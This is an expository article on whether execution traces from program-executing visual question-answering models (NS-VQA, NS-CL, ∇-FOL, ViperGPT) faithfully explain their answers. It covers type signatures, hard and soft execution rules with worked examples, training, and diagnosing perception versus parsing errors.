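# Execution Traces as Explanations in Neural Program Execution

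## What is a program-executing model, and what would make its trace a reliable explanation?

A program-executing model is a question-answering system that translates a question into a short program, then runs the program on an image or a text to get the answer. Each step of the program is an *operation* with a fixed type of input and output. For example, filter takes a group of objects and keeps, say, the red ones, while count takes a group and returns a number. Because the model computes its answer in these steps, it can also print the output of each one. The *execution trace* is the program together with the output of each operation on one input. Designers of such systems, who mostly work in neurosymbolic AI (the field that combines neural networks with explicit rules), have offered the trace as an explanation of the answer since at least 2018, but how far a user can rely on that explanation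 is less clear than it looks.

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, give a good small case. Their picture shows four simple solids, and the question is whether the red object to the left of the green cube has the same shape as the purple matte thing. To follow the steps, call the green cube A, the red object B, the purple matte thing C and the remaining solid D, and suppose that B and D both stand to the left of A. The trace then looks like this:

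| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| filter (green, cube) | all four objects | A |
| relate (left of) | A | B, D |
| filter (red) | B, D | B |
| filter (purple, matte) | all four objects | C |
| compare shapes | B, C | no |

In the original, the "no" has a probability of 0.98, and the earlier steps also produce probabilities. The first filter returns a *mask* of four numbers between 0 and 1, each the probability that one of the four objects is a green cube. Passing such probabilities from step to step is called *soft execution*. The table rounds them so that each object is either in a set or out of it, which is called *hard execution*.

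Pictures of this kind come from the *CLEVR* dataset (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which holds 100,000 computer-rendered scenes and about a million questions. A scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colours. Because a generator produced both the scenes and the questions, every picture comes with a complete and correct description (the *gold scene*) and every question with a correct program (the *gold program*). The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues worried that question-answering systems might succeed in a similar way. If a trace works, it should settle that worry for any single answer.

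*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the same approach to photographs. It has 113,000 images and 22 million questions, with a balanced subset of 1.7 million questions that makes lucky guessing harder. For a question about the colour of the apple on the white table, the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, follows the relation "on" to the apple and queries the apple's colour. These operations resemble CLEVR's, but GQA's vocabulary covers 2,690 kinds of object, attribute and relation, and its gold scenes rely on human annotations that Hudson and Manning had to clean up first.

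### Parser, perception and executor

A program-executing model has three components. The *parser* turns the question into a program. *Perception* finds the objects and predicts their attributes and relations. The *executor* runs the program on perception's output. A *module* is the code or neural network that carries out a single operation.

NS-VQA, which Yi, Wu and colleagues built for CLEVR in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), separates perception, parsing and execution most cleanly. Perception uses two neural networks. One outlines each object and labels its colour, material, size and shape, and the other estimates the object's position. Together they produce a table that takes up less than 100 bytes per image. The parser, another neural network, translates the question into a program one operation at a time. The executor has no learned components. It is a set of ordinary Python functions,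 one for each operation, and works from the table without access to the image.

Yi and colleagues trained the perception module on 4,000 rendered scenes with known contents. They started the parser on 270 questions paired with gold programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, and then improved it by trial and error, rewarding only correct answers. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly. With 90 starting programs instead of 270, accuracy was 74.4%, so even this small set of annotations mattered a good deal.

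NS-CL, the concept learner of Mao and colleagues, learns from pictures, questions and answers, without annotated programs or labels for colour or shape. Its execution is therefore soft, so that when an answer is wrong, the training procedure can work backwards through the probabilities and slightly adjust how the perception module represents "red" or "cube". Training broke down unless it started with short questions about nearly empty scenes. NS-CL reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images. Saying that it learned "from answers alone" is slightly generous, because the object detector had already learned from 4,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects, and the designers supplied the list of operations. Still, the difference in training matters for anyone reading a trace, because only the correctness of the answers ties the word "cube" to cubes in NS-CL, whereas NS-VQA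 also has labels that the rendering software supplied with each training scene.

### From module networks to written code

This line of work begins with *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015). It used an off-the-shelf grammar parser to decide how to assemble a small neural network for each question from reusable modules, such as one that finds the dog and another that classifies its colour. The modules passed heat maps over the image to one another and were trained jointly from images and answers. The layouts were simple, and the approach did poorly on questions as complex as CLEVR's. A 2017 successor with a learned parser and less constrained modules solved the accuracy problem, but according to *Transparency by Design* (2018), it did so by giving up transparency. That paper's remedy was to make the modules pass visible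 attention masks to one another again.

NS-VQA (2018) and NS-CL (2019) replaced image regions with lists of objects and used a symbolic executor to run the program. Later executors used formal logic and, according to *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), could use all the probabilities produced by perception, whereas NS-VQA kept only the most likely prediction.

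Language models then replaced the parser. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a few instructions with matching programs and had it write new programs that call ready-made vision models line by line. Their system, VisProg, needed no training of its own. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used a code-writing model to produce free-form Python. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the model wrote a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. The trace shows eight muffins, two children and a result of four.

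### What the designers promised

Yi and colleagues wrote that symbolic execution offers "full transparency to the reasoning process", letting people interpret and diagnose every step. Gupta and Kembhavi wrote that a user could check the program's logic, look at the intermediate outputs, find the error and, if needed, intervene. Surís and colleagues made the strongest claim, that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". Recent papers make similar claims. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes model-written code as a "glass-box" view of how a model solves a problem, and Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, still call NS-CL's visual reasoning "interpretable, robust, and accurate".

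When a chatbot answers a question and then gives its reasons, the reasons are more text from the same network and may have little to do with how it reached the answer. NS-VQA's trace, by contrast, includes the table of objects and the program, which are the only inputs to its executor. If the program is well formed, anyone who works through its steps by hand will therefore get the same answer. A reader can also change an entry in the table, such as "rubber" to "metal", and see what the model would have answered, which a heat map laid over the picture afterwards does not allow.

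Traces also help locate errors in practice. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a CLEVR question to which a model wrongly answered "rubber". The intermediate symbols showed that perception had misidentified a green cylinder as rubber and that the program had run correctly on that wrong input. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) manually examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets and attributed most of the errors to the vision models and very few to the programs.

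### Faithful, plausible, correct

All of these claims depend on the word "faithful" or a similar term. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that people use the word loosely. They call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

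A trace's correctness is separate from its faithfulness. An explanation is *correct* if its steps are the ones the question requires and its values match the picture, which can be measured with gold programs and gold scenes. The trace with the green cylinder was incorrect because the cylinder was not rubber, but it was faithful because the model did treat it as rubber, and it was useful because it showed this mistake. A trace can also be correct but unfaithful, if every line is right but the model did not get its answer from those steps. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with gold labels, since these encode what a model *should* do and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

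They also warn that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise", so an explanation from a model that is "transparent by design" has to pass the same tests as one computed after the fact. Their example was attention, the weights a network gives to parts of its input, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. They do not require perfect faithfulness, because faithfulness comes in degrees and a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or inputs and not for others.

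### Three claims inside one word

A trace is a reliable explanation if the program represents the question, each module performs the operation it is named for, and the recorded values caused the answer. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

The program itself can misrepresent the question. Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in their training set and found that most questions about simple properties (80 to 90%) were parsed correctly, while parses of longer questions tended to include irrelevant words. For example, one question asked whether the people in a photograph were most likely having a work day, and the parser produced "be(people, likely)" instead of "is(people, work)". Even if every module then worked perfectly, the model would be answering the wrong question. A careful reader can catch this error by reading the program, but running the program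 doesn't check it. A wrong program also sometimes produces the right answer, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the programs are correct.

The names of the modules are harder to check. Andreas and colleagues wrote that labels such as "cat" or "and" in their system are "a notational convenience". The cat module learns to look for cats only because doing so tends to produce right answers. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can answer correctly even when a module doesn't do what its name describes. In one example, the question is whether all the dogs in an image are black. The program should find the dogs, count them, and compare that number with the count of black dogs. One of the dogs was not black, and the network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed a dog. The module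 had combined finding and filtering, which are separate steps in the program. The network was given the gold program, so the parser did not cause the error. The paper calls what it measures "module-wise faithfulness", but this is agreement with human annotation, which is correctness in the terms used above. A symbolic executor removes part of this problem, because count in NS-VQA is a Python function that counts, but the labels it receives from perception are still learned.

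Whether the recorded values caused the answer depends on the system's architecture. In the first module networks, the final prediction was a weighted average of the modules' output and the guess of a separate network that saw only the question. That second network could learn, for example, that bears are usually brown. On a benchmark of ordinary photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, and the combination scored 54.8%. Someone reading only the modules' outputs would have missed one of the two causes of every answer. NS-VQA computes its answer only by executing the program, except that it picks an answer at random when the types of two neighbouring operations do not fit together.

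Recent systems differ in whether the program's output determines the answer. In *VisualCoding* (2026), the output becomes the answer directly if it passes validity and scope checks. In *Vis2State* (2026), the model writes a description of the scene and a program to run on it, receives the result, and then submits its own answer. That answer may well follow the result, but the set-up does not require this. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) treats causal relevance to the final answer as part of faithfulness for models that reason with images.

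This failure occurs in practice. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that zoom into parts of a picture before they answer. Whenever a model requested a close-up, the researchers returned one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. On one benchmark of fine visual detail, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with the real close-ups and 83.8% with the wrong ones. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because it kept requesting new close-ups until it ran out of turns. Both models leave a clear record of where they looked, but DeepEyes's record has almost no bearing on its accuracy. These models are not program executors in the strict sense, because they decide on the answer themselves, which a symbolic executor would prevent.

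Even if all three claims hold, the trace starts from perception's judgements and does not show how perception reached them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, grant that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but say they do not explain how the neural component produced its symbols. In the example of the four solids, the trace can link the model's answer of "no" to B being red, but there is only a number to explain why B counted as red.

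Yi and colleagues trained NS-VQA on a version of CLEVR in which cubes were only grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan. It scored 99.8% on new pictures that kept to this rule but 63.9% on pictures with the colours swapped, because its perception module had learned to tell shape by colour. When they gave the shape recogniser grey-scale images instead, the score on the swapped pictures rose to 98.4%. On a picture that keeps to the rule, both versions can print the same trace, even though the first version identifies a cube by its colour.

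## How do filter, relate and the other operations turn an image into an answer?

The executor receives descriptions of the objects from perception and a program from the parser. Each operation in the program applies one short rule to the output of the operation before it. Rules differ between systems, so a trace line such as "filter (cube): 0.42" means little to a reader who doesn't know which rule produced the number.

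### What the types allow

In CLEVR's programs, Johnson and colleagues distinguish an Object, which is exactly one thing in the scene, from an ObjectSet, which can hold any number of things or none. The other types are integers from 0 to 10, yes-or-no values (Bool), attribute values such as red or cube, and the four relations left, right, in front and behind. NS-CL has nearly the same list. It calls red and cube object concepts and left a relational concept, and it has a separate type for attributes, the families to which object concepts belong (red belongs to colour). Each operation has a signature, which fixes the types it accepts and returns:

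| Operation | Accepts | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| scene | nothing | ObjectSet (everything in the picture) |
| filter | ObjectSet, object concept | ObjectSet |
| unique | ObjectSet | Object |
| relate | Object, relational concept | ObjectSet |
| intersection, union | two ObjectSets | ObjectSet |
| query | Object, attribute | object concept |
| exist | ObjectSet | Bool |
| count | ObjectSet | Integer |

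Further operations compare two objects or two counts and return a Bool.

The type signatures rule out programs that make no sense in any scene. A program can't filter the output of count for red things, because a number has no colour, and it can't pass "red" to relate as a relation. But a program with valid types can still answer the wrong question. If the parser writes "cube" where the question had "sphere", every type still fits.

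The difference between Object and ObjectSet comes from the word "the". Asking for the colour of "the cube to the right of the sphere" assumes that there is exactly one such cube. The unique operation turns a set into a single object, and in CLEVR it raises an exception and flags the question as ill-posed unless the set has exactly one member. Checking signatures in advance can't reveal this problem, because the number of cubes depends on the picture. In NS-CL the conversion happens automatically whenever an operation needs a single object. Mao and colleagues show a run on "What is the color of the big metal object?" that stops with an ambiguous-reference message because the scene has more than one such object.

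NS-CL's parser also relies more on the types of concepts than on the words themselves. Hand-written rules find the concept words in the question and replace each with a slot for its type. "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" becomes a question about an attribute, an object concept, a relational concept and another object concept ("red matte object" counts as one). The parser then builds a tree of operations and picks a slot wherever an operation needs a concept. It can therefore handle a new colour word, as long as someone has added it to the list of concept words.

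*Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes G2L2, a later system with the same lead author that learns a type and a small piece of program for each word. "Shiny" takes an ObjectSet on its right and returns an ObjectSet, so it combines with "cube". Words whose types don't fit together can't form a program. NS-VQA has no such safeguard, which affects its traces.

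### Hard execution: a table and some Python

In NS-VQA, the perception stage finishes before the executor starts. It discards any detected object whose bounding box scores below 0.9 and gives each remaining object one row in the table, with a single value for each attribute and three coordinates. If red and brown scored almost equally for an object's color, the table doesn't show it.

The executor treats a set as a list of rows. Yi and colleagues give an example with six objects. Object 1 is a large grey rubber sphere, object 3 a large grey rubber cylinder and object 4 a large red metal sphere, while the other three objects are small. The question asks for the material of the grey ball that matches the cylinder in size, and the trace is as follows:

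| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| scene | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| filter (cylinder) | 3 |
| unique | object 3 |
| same size | 1, 4 |
| filter (grey) | 1 |
| filter (sphere) | 1 |
| unique | object 1 |
| query material | rubber |

The cylinder is missing from the fourth line because CLEVR defines "same size" to leave out the object itself.

Spatial relations come from the objects' coordinates. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that respect the everyday meaning of "left" and "behind", which depends on viewpoint and context, so they used a simpler definition. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. "Left" is defined the same way, using a different direction. An object can therefore count as left of another even if it is so much further from the camera that many people would sooner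 call it "behind".

Some questions need two searches, such as whether two objects have the same shape. The program is still a single sequence. A second scene operation starts a new search, and the executor keeps the first result until an operation such as union or equal shape uses both results.

An operation in this sequence can output a type that the next operation doesn't accept. The executor then raises an error flag, and NS-VQA picks a random answer from the possible outputs of the program's last operation. This answer is right half the time if the program ends in exist, and one time in eight if it ends in query colour. The trace of such a run has ordinary outputs up to the mismatch, followed by an answer that no operation produced.

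The finished system rarely answers at random. Random answers are wrong at least half the time, so at 99.8% accuracy the system can have given them to no more than about 0.4% of CLEVR's questions. But the version that started from only 90 annotated programs scored 53.7% on questions that compare two numbers, barely better than chance, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether its programs had the wrong meaning or didn't run at all.

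### Soft execution: probabilities all the way through

NS-CL keeps perception's uncertainty and passes it along. Perception turns each detected object into a long list of numbers, computed from the object's part of the image and from the image as a whole. For each attribute, a small learned network maps that list into a space of its own, so that every object has a colour vector, a shape vector and so on. Each concept also has a learned vector in the space of its attribute. The probability that object i is red depends on how closely the object's colour vector points in the same direction as the vector for red:

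P(i is red) = σ((s − γ) / τ)

Here s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, and γ and τ are constants that shift and stretch it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.5 and τ were 0.1, a similarity of 0.72 would give a probability of 0.90, and a similarity of 0.415 would give 0.30. Relations work the same way, except that the input describes a pair of objects, so "left" produces a grid with a probability for every pair.

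The operations combine these probabilities using fixed formulas with no learned parameters. In the table below, in(i) is object i's value in the mask an operation receives, and out(i) is its value in the mask the operation returns.

| Operation | Soft rule in NS-CL |
|---|---|
| filter | out(i) = min(in(i), P(i has the concept)) |
| unique | out = softmax(logit(in)) |
| relate | out(i) = sum over j of in(j) × P(i has the relation to j) |
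| intersection | out(i) = the smaller of the two inputs |
| union | out(i) = the larger of the two inputs |
| exist | the largest in(i) |
| count | the sum of all in(i) |

The unique operation applies softmax to the logits of the objects' probabilities. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which recovers the odds, and then divides by their total. Each object therefore gets its share of the total odds, and the shares add up to 1.

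Consider the question "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?" for a scene with four objects. From left to right they are a cube C, a red sphere A, another cube D and a brown sphere B. Perception is fairly sure about A but thinks B might be red too, so the mask for "red sphere" is 0.90 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.02 for each of the cubes. It rates C a cube with probability 0.97 and D with 0.90, and the spheres with 0. Its probabilities for "left of" are these:

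| | left of A | left of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The odds for "red sphere" are 0.90/0.10 = 9 for A, 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for B and 0.02 for each cube, which makes 9.47 in total. Unique therefore gives A a weight of 9/9.47, or about 0.95, and B about 0.05, with almost nothing for the cubes. (Dividing the original mask by its total would have given A only 0.73, so working with odds sharpens the choice.)

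Relate then scores each object's position relative to A and to B and takes the weighted average of the two scores. For C this gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.91. For D it gives 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.42. The filter for cubes takes the smaller of 0.91 and 0.97 for C and the smaller of 0.42 and 0.90 for D, so neither value changes, while the spheres drop to 0. Count adds the remaining values to get 1.33, which rounds to 1, the right answer.

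| Operation | Soft output | Hard output |
|---|---|---|
| scene | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 1 | A, B, C, D |
| filter (red, sphere) | A 0.90, B 0.30, C 0.02, D 0.02 | A |
| unique | A 0.95, B 0.05, C 0.00, D 0.00 | object A |
| relate (left) | A 0.04, B 0.05, C 0.91, D 0.42 | C |
| filter (cube) | A 0.00, B 0.00, C 0.91, D 0.42 | C |
| count | 1.33 | 1 |

The right column shows the hard version of the same run. An NS-VQA table for this scene would list A as the only red sphere and place D just to the right of A. Only C is to the left of A, and C is a cube, so the count is exactly 1. Mao and colleagues note that NS-CL can also run this way after training.

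If C is left of A and A is left of B, then C must be left of B, but perception gives that a probability of only 0.10, so one of the soft numbers must be wrong. NS-CL can make this kind of mistake because it rates each pair of objects separately, and its formulas don't force the ratings to agree. NS-VQA can get an object's position wrong, but the positions in its table always have a consistent order. In this run the mistake hardly affects the count, because B has a weight of only 0.05.

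Soft execution also doesn't naturally produce the exception that unique raises in CLEVR. Suppose a scene has no red sphere, and the mask is 0.05 for one object and 0.01 for three others. The shares of the odds must still add up to 1, so unique gives the first object a weight of 0.63, and later operations treat it as the probable red sphere. NS-CL therefore needs separate checks to detect empty or ambiguous references.

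To test whether one count is less than another, NS-CL subtracts the first count and 0.5 from the second, divides by 0.25 and applies σ. Even when there is no uncertainty about the objects, counts of 1 and 2 give σ(2), or 0.88. If the first count is 1.33 instead of 1, the result falls to 0.66. So a value of 0.88 in a trace can come from the formula alone.

### The same operations as logic

For each object, NS-CL's filter takes the minimum of the probabilities it combines, but it could just as well multiply them, as G2L2 by Mao, Shi and colleagues does. The G2L2 paper gives an example with three objects that have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 of being cubes and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 of being shiny. Multiplying gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.81, which add up to a count of 0.97 shiny cubes. NS-CL's minimum would give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1.

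While G2L2 is still learning what words mean, it has many candidate programs for each phrase, and it saves time by averaging their masks and continuing with the average. It replaces the minimum with multiplication because filtering the average then gives the same result as averaging the filtered masks, which is generally not true with a minimum.

Taking a minimum also requires the scores to be on the same scale. NS-CL's scores are, because σ turns them all into probabilities. LEFT, a 2024 system, used unbounded raw scores, and *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports that on CLEVR the scores for different concepts covered very different ranges. When LEFT combined red and rubber with a minimum, it often undervalued red. To fix this, *NeSyCoCo* puts the scores on a common scale and combines them with softer functions.

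Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues objected in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2020) that the operators of both NS-VQA and NS-CL were heuristics made for one dataset's programs. Their system, ∇-FOL, translates a yes-or-no question into a formula in first-order logic, the formal language of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". "Is there a chair to the left of all other objects?" becomes "there exists an X such that, for all Y, X is a chair and X is left of Y". The system then computes the probability that the formula is true of the image.

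The obvious way to compute this probability is to try every assignment of objects to X, Y and any further variables, but the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of variables. ∇-FOL deals with one variable at a time and passes a mask from step to step, which turns the logical formula back into a program. It needs only a few rules:

| Operation | Rule in ∇-FOL |
|---|---|
| filter | out(i) = in(i) × P(i has the concept) |
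| not | out(i) = 1 − in(i) |
| for all | the product of all in(i) |
| there exists | 1 − the product of all (1 − in(i)) |
| relate | for each i, multiply in(j) by P(i has the relation to j) for every j, then apply "there exists" or "for all" |

The rule for "there exists" follows from the others. A matching object exists unless every object fails to match, so the rule multiplies the objects' probabilities of not matching and subtracts the product from 1.

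None of these rules counts objects, so the question about the four objects has to become "Is there a cube left of the red sphere?" ∇-FOL's version of relate treats "the red sphere" as "some red sphere", and there is no unique operation. If we start from the same mask and again ignore the cubes as possible red spheres, which is a small approximation, relate gives C a value of 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.10), or 0.86. It gives D a value of 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.40) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.90), or 0.53. Multiplying each value by the object's probability of being a cube gives 0.83 for C and 0.48 for D, and "there exists" combines these into 1 − 0.17 × 0.52, or 0.91.

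NS-CL also answers this question with 0.91, the larger of 0.91 and 0.42. The answers agree only because of these particular numbers. The intermediate masks differ, and with other numbers the two sets of formulas can give different answers.

∇-FOL answers "yes" if the final probability exceeds a threshold. For an open question, such as what colour a chair is, it runs one yes-or-no question for every plausible colour and picks the one with the highest probability. Amizadeh and colleagues applied it to GQA's photographs. A fixed compiler translates GQA's operations into the basic rules, and the resulting language covers 98% of the dataset's questions.

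The derivation from logic relies on an independence assumption. Multiplying two probabilities gives the probability that both facts are true only if the facts are independent, and Amizadeh and colleagues assume that all perceptual judgements are independent once the visual features of the scene are known. They call this "a viable assumption", but it clearly fails in some cases. For example, a program that filters for red twice squares the probability of red, even though the second filter adds no information.

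They also built a version that departs from pure logic. After each operation, a small neural network that reads the concepts in the program can raise or lower the values in the mask. The adjustment is

C(α) = cα^a / (cα^a + d(1 − c)(1 − α)^b)

where α is the old value and the network chooses a, b, c and d. With a, b and d at 1 and c at 0.5, the formula leaves α as it is. With c at 0.8 instead, a value of 0.40 becomes 0.73. The network may learn, for example, to raise the values for "broken wooden chair" because perception often fails to notice that chairs are broken. On GQA's balanced test-development set, this lifted accuracy from 51.5% to 54.8%. It also gives each mask an additional cause that has nothing to do with the picture in question, and a trace that prints only the adjusted numbers would hide it.

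### Training by gradients and by reward

Soft execution is used mainly for training because it lets small changes in a probability change the result slightly, which gradient-based training requires. In a hard run, moving D slightly changes nothing until D crosses to the other side of A, when the count jumps from 1 to 2.

The formulas determine how much training adjusts each probability. Suppose perception had mixed up the two spheres in the example and B was really the red one. Both cubes are left of B, so the correct answer would be 2, and training would push the count up from 1.33. Adding 0.01 to the probability that D is left of A raises the count by 0.0095, because A has nearly all the weight. Adding 0.01 to the probability that C is left of B raises it by less than 0.0005, even though that probability really is too low.

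The correction most needed in perception is to shift weight from A to B, but this would lower the count, because the cubes' probabilities of being left of A add up to 1.35 and those of being left of B only to 1.00. Training on this question alone would therefore raise NS-CL's probability that D is left of A, which is false, and slightly lower its probability that B is red. Only training on other questions and scenes can undo this. C and D would not change the concept "cube" here, because a minimum responds only to its smaller input, which in both cases is the value from relate. In ∇-FOL, where filter multiplies, "cube" would get part of the adjustment.

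Mao and colleagues reduced such confusion by controlling the order of training. NS-CL first learned object concepts from the shortest programs, then learned relations while its object concepts stayed fixed, and finally trained on the full range of questions. In CLEVR, a filter follows every relate operation, which made relations hard to learn, so they also had to add questions such as "How many objects are left of the cube?" Even so, NS-CL classified spatial relations less accurately than colours, shapes, materials and sizes, which it got right about 99% of the time.

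Gradients can't train the parser in the same way, because a program is a series of discrete choices, such as count or exist, with nothing in between. NS-VQA and NS-CL instead use a trial-and-error method called REINFORCE. The parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and the parser receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes rewarded programs more probable. ∇-FOL avoids the problem by training its parser directly on GQA's annotated programs.

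Rewards are rare when most sampled programs are wrong. In the third of its four training stages, NS-CL therefore holds perception fixed, tries every valid program for a question and keeps those that give the correct answer. The parser learns from all of them, with more weight on the programs it already considers likely. Neither sampling nor exhaustive search checks whether a program matches the question's meaning, so a program that reaches the correct answer by luck is also rewarded.

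## Can a trace show whether perception or parsing caused a wrong answer?

The obvious way to find out why a program-executing model got a question wrong is to read down the trace until a line looks wrong. Mao and colleagues published several of NS-CL's failures for this kind of diagnosis, and it works well on one of them. The question asks for the colour of the big box to the left of the blue metal cylinder. The first operation looks for a blue metal cylinder and finds none, so the run stops. The program fits the question, so the error is probably in perception. NS-CL's predicted attributes confirm this, since it classified the cylinder as blue, small and rubber, but the cylinder in the picture is metal.

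Other traces are harder to interpret. The ambiguous-reference message for "the big metal object", which Mao and colleagues present as a valid check on the question, would also appear if the parser had dropped "cube" from a question about a big metal cube, or if perception had mistaken a rubber object for a metal one. A reader can rule out the dropped word by comparing the program with the question, but has to look at the picture to rule out the mistaken material.

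In a scene from the video game Minecraft, NS-CL's detector missed a pig hiding behind a big tree. The trace in such a case can describe every object it lists correctly, because the missed object has no row. Two other errors come from VQS, a set of photographs with questions written by people. In one, NS-CL mistook another sport for frisbee. In the other, it selected a dish instead of the cake but still gave the right answer, so anyone who reads traces only after wrong answers would miss the error.

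In each case, somebody compared the trace with the picture and found a wrong line. That doesn't show that the line caused the wrong answer, because a trace can contain several mistakes, some of which have little effect on the answer. In the soft run on the four objects, for instance, perception gave a probability of only 0.10 to a relation that had to be true, and this hardly changed the count. So reading a trace can identify a possible cause, but we need another way to check it.

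### Running the case again with correct parts

A researcher can test a suspect component by replacing its output with a correct one and running the program again. CLEVR has gold scenes and gold programs, so the researcher can rerun a wrongly answered question in three ways: with the gold scene and the model's own program, with the gold program and the model's own scene, and with both gold.

Consider a picture that contains only a metal cube and a rubber cylinder, and the question "How many metal cubes are there?" The right answer is 1, and the model answers 2. Here are four ways in which that could happen, with the answer that each rerun would give:

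| What went wrong | Gold scene | Gold program | Both gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception labels the cylinder a metal cube | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The program counts every object | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The program counts all cubes, and perception labels the cylinder a rubber cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The program counts every object, and perception labels the cylinder a metal cube | 2 | 2 | 1 |

People who ask whether perception or parsing was to blame usually have cases like the top two rows in mind. In the third row, the program left out "metal" and perception mislabelled the cylinder. Correcting either mistake fixes the answer, so neither can be singled out as the real cause.

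The fourth row is more misleading because the answer changes only when both components are corrected. Someone who tries only the gold scene still gets 2 and may conclude that perception was fine, even though it mislabelled an object.

These joint cases also affect error statistics. A study might attribute an error to perception whenever the gold scene fixes it, and to the parser whenever the gold program fixes it. It would then count errors in the third row twice and leave out those in the fourth row, so the two percentages may not add up to 100. If the answer is still wrong with both the gold scene and the gold program, the fault is in the executor or the annotations.

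Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose perception overlooks the cylinder, as it overlooked the pig, and the program counts every object. The model answers 1, which is right. With the gold scene it answers 2, so correcting perception alone makes the answer wrong.

These problems also occur outside question answering. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied systems built from a chain of learned components, using image captioning as their case. They found blame hard to assign because errors can spread, grow or disappear along the chain. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes one of the captioning system's failures, the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a nonexistent blender, though with fairly low confidence. The language model then wrote a sentence that made little sense even given the words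 it had received. That sentence ranked only 108th of 500 candidates but still became the caption. Every component contributed to the bad caption, and none made up for the others' mistakes.

Photographs like that one seldom come with a gold scene, so Nushi and colleagues had human workers simulate possible fixes to individual components and measured how much each fix would improve the whole system. This helps researchers decide what to fix without having to blame a joint error on a single component.

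Mao and colleagues ran half of the test on NS-CL. They executed the parser's programs on CLEVR's gold scenes, counting invalid and ambiguous programs as failures, and got more than 99.9% of the answers right, compared with 98.9% using NS-CL's own perception. Perfect perception therefore cuts the error rate from 1.1% to at most 0.1%, correcting at least ten of every eleven wrong answers. The parser might still be at fault in a few of these cases, since a wrong program can return the right answer on a particular scene, but for most of NS-CL's errors on CLEVR, perception is clearly the part to examine.

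Correcting part of the scene is often more informative than replacing all of it with the gold scene. For the blue cylinder, we can change "rubber" to "metal" in its description and run the program again. If the program then returns the right colour, we know which judgement mattered and which component made it.

### When the shape recogniser learned colour

NS-VQA's trouble with colours is the best worked example of this kind of test. Yi and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 63.9% on CLEVR-CoGenT, the version of CLEVR with swapped colours. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the perception module had failed on the new combinations or the parser had adapted to the restricted training set.

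They therefore replaced only the perception module, using one trained on ordinary CLEVR pictures, where any shape can have any colour. The parser had still seen only questions from the restricted set, and the executor was unchanged. Accuracy on the swapped pictures rose to 99.7%, which cut the share of wrong answers from 36.1% to 0.3%, so the new perception module must have corrected at least 99% of them. The new scenes were still predicted, not gold, but the result leaves very few errors that the parser or executor could have caused.

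In this case, a red cube would appear in the trace's table as a red cylinder. A reader with the picture at hand could see that the shape was wrong, but nothing in the trace would show why. To suspect colour, the reader would have to collect many such errors and sort them by the colour of the object. The version with a grey-scale shape recogniser, which scored 98.4%, tests that suspicion directly, because it removes colour from the input of the only network that shouldn't need it.

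It doesn't quite close the gap to 99.7%. Grey-scale pictures lower the score by only 0.2 points on the familiar colour pairings, so the loss of colour itself probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

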